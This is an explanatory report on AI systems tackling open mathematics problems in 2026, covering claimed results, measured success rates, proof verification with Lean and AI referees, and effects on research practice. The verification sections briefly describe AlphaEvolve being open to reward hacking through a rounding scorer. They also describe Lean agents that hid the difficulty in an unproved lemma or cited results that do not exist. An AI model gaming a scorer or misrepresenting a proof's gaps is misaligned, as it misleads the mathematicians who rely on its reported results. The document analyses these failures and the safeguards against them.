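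The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, which for large n is fewer than cⁿ for every c above 1. That could still be far too many to be practical, so the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

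A claimed result about matrix multiplication followed in November. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it could eventually reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's claim that an AI-generated proof shows the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling n would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

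The two halves of this result differ in the same way as the Jacobian counterexample and an ordinary theorem. One algorithm is enough to show that 9/4 is achievable, and outside researchers soon proved again that the faster method works. A proof that nothing beats 9/4 has to rule out every possible algorithm. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved later that month, also covers infinitely many cases. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Mathematicians extend the function to the other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all of its other zeros have real part 1/2, which tightly limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but checking finitely many zeros could not prove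 the hypothesis. Liu notes that the method also extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A continuous match pairs up the points of two spaces so that nearby points stay nearby, and a smooth match also has no creases. Mathematicians have known since 1956 that the equivalent statement is false in seven dimensions. OpenAI's six papers construct four-dimensional counterexamples, and the main result has a Lean proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

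### How often do the systems succeed?

A list of solved problems leaves out the failures, so it doesn't show how often AI systems succeed. But several groups have recorded how many problems their systems tried.

Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. The agent included an AI checker, which passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded them:

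- 12 were too ambiguous to grade, which left 200.
- 137 of the 200 were fundamentally wrong.
- 63 were technically correct, but 50 of these answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one.
- 13 correctly answered the intended question.
- 8 of the 13 turned out to have solutions in the literature, which left 5 that seemed new.

Nearly two thirds of the answers the AI checker passed were wrong, and a Lean proof wouldn't have helped with the 50 that answered the wrong question. The count of new solutions was once nine but fell as experts found earlier work, and both Liu and Quanta Magazine now put it at four. The team judged none of the five substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

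A second Google DeepMind team required Lean proofs from the start. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried 353 Erdős problems already stated in Lean, and their best agent resolved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work that records number patterns and guesses about them. A simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest.

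First Proof is a series of tests run by mathematicians. The questions arose in their colleagues' research, and those colleagues have solved them but not yet published the answers, so the solutions aren't on the internet. The first round, in February 2026, was informal. Anyone could try the ten problems for a week, and *First Proof* (2026) cautions against treating them as a benchmark. OpenAI estimated in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its internal model's ten proofs were probably correct. It had earlier been confident in another but changed its mind. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to the model, and they had picked the best of several attempts. Aletheia produced six proofs that most assessors accepted.

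In the second round, in May and June, the organisers ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. ProofCouncil, a harness that calls several commercial models, produced passing proofs for six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, did so for five each, and a harness from Princeton for one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof.

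ProofCouncil submitted nothing on one problem because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven".

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on work that led to problem 6, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth had spent only about a third of his working time for two weeks on problem 4, but none of the systems came close to solving it.

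In the third round, held in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and the model GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Three other systems scored four, three and zero, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

Adamczewski and Bloom built a harder test, for which Bloom picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra resolved two problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none.

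OpenAI has made the largest set of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems before its October release and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 groups of related results.

| Test | Problems tried | What counted as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
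| Feng and colleagues, all valid answers | 700 | Correct answer to the intended question, old or new | 13 | 1.9% |
| Feng and colleagues, new answers only | 700 | As above, with no earlier solution found | 5 | 0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős | 353 | Lean proof | 9 | 2.5% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS | 492 | Lean proof | 44 | 8.9% |
| First Proof, round 1, OpenAI | 10 | OpenAI's estimate after expert feedback | at least 5 | at least 50% |
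| First Proof, round 1, Aletheia | 10 | Accepted by most assessors | 6 | 60% |
| First Proof, round 2, best system | 10 | Referees wanted minor revisions at most | 6 | 60% |
| First Proof, round 3, best system | 10 | Referees' score of at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | Lean proof for $300 or less | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | Group of related results, many unverified on release | 372 | about 9% |

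### Why these rates can't be compared

Success rates range from under 1% to 90%, mostly because of the choice of problems. Every First Proof problem already had a proof, at most eight pages long in the second round, whereas an open Erdős problem may need a 200-page proof or an idea that nobody has had. Before the second round, the First Proof organisers tested problems on several leading models and used ten that those models had failed to solve in 30 minutes. Without that screening, the scores would probably have been higher.

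Bloom's 68 problems were hard by design, whereas the 700 in the Gemini study were all the problems labeled "open" on the website. GPT-6 Astra's 3% is therefore a far greater achievement than Aletheia's 1.9%, most of which came from finding existing solutions.

The definition of success matters almost as much. Adamczewski and Bloom re-examined the nine Erdős results of Tsoukalas and colleagues and found that they belong to seven problems, some of which have several parts or variants. Only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved, which would make the rate about 1%. The rate for OpenAI's October release also depends on what is counted. Counting the 722 manuscripts instead of the 372 groups gives 18%, and leaving out the half that were unverified on release brings it back to about 9%.

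Requiring proofs in Lean can make a success rate more trustworthy, but it can also lower the rate. A model may find a correct argument that relies on standard theorems missing from Lean's library, and then it must prove those theorems too. First Proof's referees accepted ordinary mathematical prose, so systems attempting its problems didn't have this difficulty.

Even the rounds of First Proof don't show a clear trend. ProofCouncil's score rose from six to nine, but the problems and scoring rule were different and newer models were available. With only ten problems in each round, one or two lucky choices would change the score noticeably. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that benchmark scores and solutions to open problems are different kinds of achievement and can't be placed on one scale.

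### The effect of publishing only successes

For most of the famous results, no success rate is available. Terence Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not". A company that solves ten problems out of 20 can publish the same announcement as one that solves ten out of 2,000.

Reporting only successes also makes hard open problems look cheaper to solve than they are. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and failed on 66. At $300 for each failure, its attempts cost about $10,000 per solution.

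The two researchers then made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved problems. One was the oldest on Bloom's website, which Erdős posed in 1931. It asks how small the largest number in a set of positive whole numbers can be if every selection from the set must have a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. Across all problems, the attempts cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

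Repeating attempts helped less than the simple formula based on the average success rate would predict, because success varied widely between problems. The model succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four attempts at another, but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others.

OpenAI put the computing cost of its ten August results at roughly $2,000. The company's wording suggests that this was the total, or $200 per result, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to be the cost of each. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent similar sums on without success. Either figure therefore excludes failed attempts and doesn't show how much it costs on average to get a solution.

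First Proof's second round is one of the few tests that report the full cost, including failures. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, or about $23 per passing proof. ProofCouncil cost $3,186, or $531 per passing proof, and the Los Angeles harness cost $4,799, or $960 per passing proof. For the extra money, ProofCouncil produced two proofs that ChatGPT alone did not, including one on random processes that used a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

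OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its September result about the equations of fluid flow. The company said the average result in its October release needed only a fraction of that computing power.

The October release was more informative than the August one because OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried. It also showed how quickly a success rate can go out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems (25%) as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. The best model in the original test had solved 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3% comes from one attempt per problem on a fixed budget, while the 25% counts every solution by anyone, with or without AI, however many attempts it took.

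## How are AI-written proofs found and checked, and what can still go wrong?

Most AI systems that write mathematics alternate between generating something and checking it. They differ mainly in the checker, which can be Lean's kernel, a program that computes a score, or another language model that reads English.

### A writer and a referee working in English

Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe Rethlas, a pair of agents that write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical English. It works as follows:

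1. A writing agent explores the problem. It has written instructions for common habits of mathematicians, such as working out small examples, looking for counterexamples and splitting a problem into parts, and it chooses among them as it goes. It can also search about 13.6 million statements from mathematical papers.
2. The writing agent sets out a proof as a series of lemmas, which are smaller results that lead up to the main one.
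3. A refereeing agent checks each step, and also checks that every cited theorem exists and applies. It returns a list of errors and gaps.
4. If the list is empty, Rethlas stops. Otherwise the writing agent revises the proof and submits it again.

The writing agent keeps notes on failed attempts so that it doesn't repeat them. The referee starts afresh each time, with only the draft and its references. Liu, who helped build Rethlas, compares this to peer review, since authors tend to believe their own proofs. But in most of the experiments both agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4, so they may well have missed some of the same errors.

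One test was a question D. D. Anderson posed in 2014 about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication, like the whole numbers. Anderson asked whether one property of certain rings implies a slightly stronger one. Rethlas drafted three plans, and two failed. Meanwhile, its searches found a theorem by Jensen that doesn't look related to the question and that few people outside the specialty would have found. The theorem led to a fourth plan, which produced a counterexample after about 45 minutes.

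The referee is supposed to check citations but can miss errors. In another problem, the proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas requires the full statement of every cited result, and according to Liu, the agent cited a survey article instead to avoid reproducing the book's text. The theorem it cited there doesn't include the part the proof needed, and the mistake was still in the finished proof.

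Such mistakes become more serious as proofs get longer. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, gives small problems to several writing agents at once and stores each accepted result as a "fact" that the others can use. In one run it stored 3,157 facts, and the final proof needed 499 of them. If each fact had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 499 were right would be less than 1%. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it would be about 61%.

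### Writing in Lean and repairing what fails

Tsoukalas and colleagues avoided this problem by having their agents write in Lean from the start. Their basic agent receives a file with the statement to prove and, in place of the proof, the Lean keyword "sorry", which lets a file compile with a gap in it. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit, so that it can't make the problem easier by changing the statement.

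The agent replaces "sorry" with an attempted proof, often broken into lemmas that contain their own "sorry". Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages, which the model uses for its next edit. After a number of edits, the agent writes a comment on what it has learned, and a new session starts from the edited file. The loop ends when the file compiles without "sorry" and a final check confirms that the statement hasn't changed.

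Running the checker takes much less time than running the language model. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public service that writes Lean proofs on request, reports that Lean takes 9% of the running time and the language model takes 86%.

The team's stronger agent adds two things to this loop. The first is AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system trained to prove theorems in Lean, which the agent can call to fill a particular gap. Erdős problem 125 is an example of how this helps. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem is whether, for all large enough N, sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N.

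The agent guessed that they don't and split the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The agent then broke that part into smaller lemmas, including one about powers of 3 and powers of 4 that nearly coincide. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest.

The other addition is a shared collection of unfinished proofs. The basic agent's parallel attempts share no information, whereas each of the stronger agent's attempts can start from any proof in the collection. A cheaper language model compares these proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The comparisons produce ratings like those of chess players, and the search mostly continues from highly rated proofs. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the agents also share a record of AlphaProof's results, so they don't have to run it on the same lemma twice.

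These additions helped less than the team expected. The basic agent cost two to five times as much as the stronger one on two of the hardest Erdős problems, but about half as much on most of the others. The choice of language model mattered more, since the basic agent solved none of the problems when it ran on smaller models.

In many unfinished proofs, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and had left "sorry" in place of the lemma's proof. In others, it had marked a lemma as a known result from the literature, but no such result existed. Both gaps are easy to spot in Lean because the "sorry" is still there, but in an English proof they could look like a routine step or an ordinary citation.

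### Searching for a better number

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for mathematical objects instead of proofs. A language model writes short programs, each program produces a candidate object, and a separate program scores that object. AlphaEvolve keeps the higher-scoring programs and gives some of them to the model as a starting point for the next round.

One problem AlphaEvolve worked on was how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, as anyone can see by arranging coins around a coin. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the record at the time. A computer can quickly verify the arrangement by checking the distance between the balls in each of the 175,528 pairs. This proves that 593 balls fit, but it doesn't rule out a larger arrangement.

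Liu notes that systems like this work best when the goal is a number that a program can compute. Lean provides no such number, since it rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects one with fifty. Tsoukalas and colleagues introduced their chess-style ratings to make up for this. A bad rating can waste time, but it can't make a false proof pass, because the final proof must still pass Lean's check.

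AlphaEvolve judges results only by their score, which leaves it open to reward hacking. For example, if the scoring program rounds distances to six decimal places, a long search may find balls that overlap by a ten-millionth, and the program will count them as a new record. Exact arithmetic prevents this error.

An AI can also search for a number and a proof together. In one problem about an optimisation method, Tsoukalas and colleagues left the method's step sizes blank. Their agent chose them while writing the proof, and its choice had a better guarantee than mathematicians had proved before.

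### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms, but not that the statement is the intended one, and the difference can be subtle. "Density" has several meanings in number theory, and the Lean version of problem 125 used one that Erdős's wording allowed. After the agent proved that version, the problem's wording changed to "lower density", and the agent had to solve it again. In another case, the agent answered a question by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team then found a likely counterexample by numerical search, and the agent proved in Lean that it worked.

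Lean's own conventions can also change a statement's meaning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. A text defines n as the smallest whole number with a certain property, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and includes the equation (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If no number has the property, n and r don't exist and the equation is meaningless. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean takes n = 0 and r = 1 and accepts the equation.

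Several checks can guard against this. For number sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent to prove that the formal definition gives the right first few terms. Ju and colleagues used Comparator, a program that checks that the theorem in a finished Lean project matches a short, human-reviewed version and that the proof uses no extra axioms. Somebody still has to read that version, but it is far shorter than the proof.

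Relying on AI to check that translations are faithful can go badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with mostly other AI systems checking the translations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the result. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements were done, and couldn't find a single one without a fatal error.

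### The forced Navier–Stokes proof

A Lean proof may also differ from the English proof that it accompanies. This became a public dispute after OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how thick it is) and f an outside force, such as stirring. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a suitable force acts on the fluid, and published about 230,000 lines of Lean and an English paper.

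The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for this problem, lists four statements that would settle it. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI's result covers statements (C) and (D), which allow a force, but not (B), which allows none. Liu calls the forced version less interesting and says experts expected it to be much easier. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without any force. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but they had not yet released the proof's numerical part when Liu described it.

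Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found two estimates that don't match. The simpler one concerns a function G whose rate of change in a fixed direction is a given function F. The paper claims that controlling m + 4 derivatives of F is enough to control m derivatives of G, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires controlling m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break F into waves of different frequencies k. If s derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about |k|^(−s). Taking m derivatives of G multiplies this bound by |k|^m, and recovering G from F can multiply it by another |k|. The result is |k|^(m + 1 − s), which is |k|^(−3) for s = m + 4 and |k|^(−4) for s = m + 5. Both have a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies, so both arguments can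 work, but the Lean theorem is weaker because it needs one more derivative of F. This probably doesn't matter for the final result, since F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

The other, larger mismatch is in an estimate of the effect of pressure. The Lean code uses a different argument there and reaches a bound with an extra quantity. Neither bound clearly implies the other.

Both of these examples are steps in the proof, although Liu describes the dispute as partly about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but they object that it doesn't show that the English proof is right. They don't claim that the English proof is wrong.

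They illustrate the problem with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 at x = 0, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors. A loop that stops when Lean accepts the theorem will often do this, because it can finish only by repairing or replacing a bad argument.

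The Lean version is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a forced flow can blow up. But the matching Lean theorem doesn't establish the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives, so a mathematician who wants to use that estimate in another proof can't rely on the Lean version for it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. This doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular paper. They checked two estimates themselves with help from GPT-6 Astra, although they found the work slow.

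### The October release

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October look like a natural experiment because only some had Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many did, and that OpenAI warned of possible problems in some of the rest.

The sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts was found within a day of their release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on such an error, so if a manuscript with this kind of mistake had an accepted Lean version, that version must have taken a different route or proved a different statement.

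However, the release doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate either group's error rate reliably. OpenAI didn't choose at random which results to formalise, and results in subjects that Lean's library covers well are easier to formalise. The three withdrawn manuscripts and the fourteen revised ones make up about 2% of the total, but these corrections cover only the problems people had noticed so far, and few people could have read hundreds of research papers closely in a matter of days.

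### How well can AI referee English proofs?

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found many more mistakes when they looked closely at a few OpenAI manuscripts. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, they applied an automatic referee, OSVerify, to 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. According to Liu, the subjects include the unit-distance problem and the four-dimensional Kakeya problem. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each preprint, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions all held after revision.

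OSVerify separates finding errors from confirming them. One agent reads the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and lists anything that might be wrong. For each suspected error, another agent receives the full proof and judges 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious. OSVerify rejects the proof if the agent judges any one error serious in enough of the 16 attempts.

The reason for this design is that confirming an error is easier than finding one. When an older model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whole solutions to First Proof problems, it rated a random wrong solution as more suspicious than a random correct one about 68% of the time. When it judged suspected errors instead, it rated a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one about 90% of the time.

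Nie and colleagues measured how many wrong proofs get through if the referee may reject at most 5% of the correct ones. The table gives the false acceptance rates for gpt-oss-120b. The second column shows the results of a vote in which the model judges 16 times whether the whole proof is correct. For the last column, the team also trained the agent that confirms errors.

| Proofs | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
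|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| First Proof (research level) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

OSVerify is clearly better than voting, but it still passes about 40% of the wrong research-level proofs. If 1% of submitted proofs were correct, an expert would have to read about 45 accepted proofs to find a correct one, compared with 100 without any filter. The real figure could be worse, because the team set the rejection threshold on the same proofs they used for the test. There were also only 35 correct First Proof solutions, so the 5% limit allowed OSVerify to reject just one of them.

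However, the team deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems too hard for the model checking them. Current models probably do better. The team used a leading model to review the OpenAI preprints, but a false acceptance rate can't be calculated from that review because nobody knows how many mistakes the model missed.

Two other cases suggest that strong models still miss serious errors when they simply read a proof. Liu and two colleagues ran twelve rounds of AI checks on a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. The checks used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and found nothing. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs.

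In the second case, a mathematician used AI to write a proof of another conjecture, and OSVerify found a major error that an AI reviewer had missed. After a repair, three more AI reviews found no problems, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. Liu co-authored both OSVerify and the Manin paper. Successes like these are also more likely to be published than failures.

A referee that checks proofs in English can also be good enough to guide a search for proofs. Nie and colleagues replaced Rethlas's own referee with OSVerify and tried the system on three open statements from the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. The system proved all three without using Lean, and experts later confirmed the proofs.

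### Is mathematics verifiable without Lean?

A short program can often exactly check objects such as a counterexample or an arrangement of balls, so no one has to formalise anything.

A long proof in English is harder to check than one written in Lean. Mathematicians agree on what a correct proof is, while most open-ended tasks have no such agreed standard. But expert review is slow, and the cheaper AI referees still accept many wrong proofs. A verifiable task needs a quick, cheap and accurate check, so a long English proof doesn't qualify until somebody translates it into Lean.

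That translation is becoming cheaper. After Rethlas answered Anderson's question, Ju and colleagues gave its proof to Archon, an agent that writes Lean. Archon produced about 19,000 lines in 80 hours and filled several gaps in the English proof. People only had to download paywalled papers. The work cost about $100, based on using about 70% of a week's allowance on three $200-a-month subscriptions. The team estimates that an expert writes 150 to 250 lines a day, so the same amount of code would take one person 76 to 127 working days.

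Even so, checking the proof took about a hundred times as long as the 45 minutes needed to find it. Attempts to formalise a proof can also fail. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised the main theorems of two AI-assisted papers on Erdős problems by proving 258 lemmas and theorems. The commercial agent Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Success also depends on the area of mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed. In other areas, someone must first add the missing background to the library, and any mistake in a definition affects every result that uses it.

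An AI-written proof that exists only in English therefore belongs nearer the middle of the scale from verifiable to open-ended, close to a program that has passed its tests. In both cases, people have looked for errors in some places and found none. How strongly this suggests that the proof or program is correct depends on how thoroughly they looked.

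## Has mathematical research as a whole become faster?

AI has made mathematicians much faster at solving problems that have already been stated. But research also includes choosing questions, building theories, and understanding and communicating proofs, and nobody seems to have timed these activities before and after AI. Indirect evidence suggests that AI can help people understand a famous result quickly, is straining peer review, and may make good questions harder to find. Mathematicians therefore get more results per year, but research as a whole may not be faster, because one slow stage can delay the rest.

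### Elliptic curves: a faster search with an old method

An equation such as y² = x³ − 2 defines an elliptic curve. Number theorists study its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), because 5² = 3³ − 2. The line that just touches the curve there crosses it again at another rational point, (1.29, 0.383). Similar steps eventually produce every rational point on this curve. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent starting points required to produce all its rational points this way, so this curve has rank 1.

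Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. According to Quanta Magazine, Zev Klagsbrun offered him computing power and fast code in 2019 and persuaded him to resume the search. In August 2024 they found a curve of rank at least 29.

The next two records took days. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* dates the record for rank at least 30 to 20 August 2026 and the record for rank at least 31 to 23 August. Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell found both curves with an internal version of Claude. According to Bischoff in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, they know the field well, but their prompt was relatively simple.

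By 17 October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians. Their curve has rank at least 32. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent points on it, so anyone with a computer can check the claim.

Epoch AI had hoped that an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea", but that doesn't seem to have happened. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that the AI-assisted searches behind the new records used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

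The technique starts from a surface that splits into infinitely many elliptic curves, all but a few of which have at least 17 independent points. A filter picks out promising curves, and a computer searches those for more points. According to Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024), the 2024 search used the same surface as the 2006 record and found 12 more independent points on one curve, for a total of 29.

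AI shortened the search from years to days. But three new records in two months can't show that ranks have no limit, because no finite list of examples could. That would take a theoretical argument, which a faster search doesn't provide.

### Are good questions running out?

Most of the problems that AI systems have solved came from people, although machine-learning systems were already generating mathematical conjectures in 2021. Anyone can create an unsolved problem by asking for the factors of a random 500-digit number, but problems that teach people something when they try to solve them are scarce.

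Terence Tao worries that AI is using up good open problems, which he describes as "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The worry makes sense if working on an open problem has value beyond the answer. A mathematician who spends three years on a hard question may develop methods useful elsewhere, train a student on part of it and find better questions. If a model solves the problem in an afternoon, mathematicians get the answer but may not get these other benefits.

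Tao also points out that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Good questions could then become even scarcer, because people often find them by hearing about each other's unfinished work.

Disputes over such races have already begun. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) covers one involving OpenAI and the twin prime conjecture. Liu asks colleagues not to use AI to finish work that someone else has announced in a seminar. Liu also describes a type of mathematician who keeps every idea secret until the work is done, but calls this type a caricature, and it isn't clear how many mathematicians behave this way.

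Good problems will run out only if mathematicians solve them faster than they find new ones. They are solving them faster than before. A quarter of the 68 Erdős problems that Bloom selected in August had solutions by the end of October.

Solving problems also produces new ones, though nobody counts them. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that the exponent in the unit-distance problem can't exceed 4/3. Now that Erdős's conjecture has turned out to be false, the exponent's true value is unknown, and there is no obvious guess. The Jacobian counterexample likewise leaves the two-dimensional case open.

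It may take years to learn whether such questions are as fruitful as the old ones. Tao's argument is most convincing for famous, precisely stated problems, since AI companies like to work on those. It is weaker for mathematics as a whole, where many questions are too vague to give to a model.

Choosing what to work on has also become harder because a plan can go out of date before anyone carries it out. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard suggested that departments might accept research statements without future plans when hiring and promoting people. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that they suggested this because research is changing so quickly.

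### Theories take decades to judge

A theory is a system of definitions and results that organises many problems. Lean can check the theorems in it, but it can't check whether the definitions were worth making.

The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* uses an example from astronomy to illustrate the difficulty. Copernicus was right that the planets go round the sun, but he gave them circular orbits, and his model made worse predictions than the older one. A checker that rewarded accurate predictions would have rejected the better theory. People needed decades or longer to see which theory was right.

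So there could hardly be good evidence yet that AI speeds up theory-building, even if it does. Liu reports that some mathematicians think AI is still weak at it. But one of Liu's own case studies describes using Pharos, a successor to the Danus system, to create a framework that unifies two problems. That is a modest beginning compared with the Langlands program, which has guided research in several areas of mathematics for more than half a century.

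### Understanding an AI proof

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that a good proof offers more than certainty. It has a kind of plot that shows readers which steps matter most, which ideas are new and which parts are routine. This helps them judge whether the method would work on other problems. It also makes errors easier to repair, because someone who knows the strategy can often fix a wrong sign without giving up the argument.

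They warned in March that AI was separating the ability to prove theorems from the reasoning people use to find and understand them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, with roughly 17 million lines of Lean that would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. Most mathematicians will have to learn why it works from a short note and whatever explanations people write later.

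Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only its residue. If so, a proof that nobody understands adds very little. This seems too strong, because many people use theorems without reading the proofs. An engineer using a result about error-correcting codes, for example, mainly needs it to be true. But mathematicians usually need to understand existing proofs to prove new theorems.

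OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, which Andrew Granville and other number theorists had tried for decades to show. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a zero of certain L-functions at a real number very close to 1. L-functions are similar to the zeta function and describe, for example, how the primes divide among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. If a Landau–Siegel zero existed, primes would strongly favour some remainders over others, when divided by a certain number, for a long stretch.

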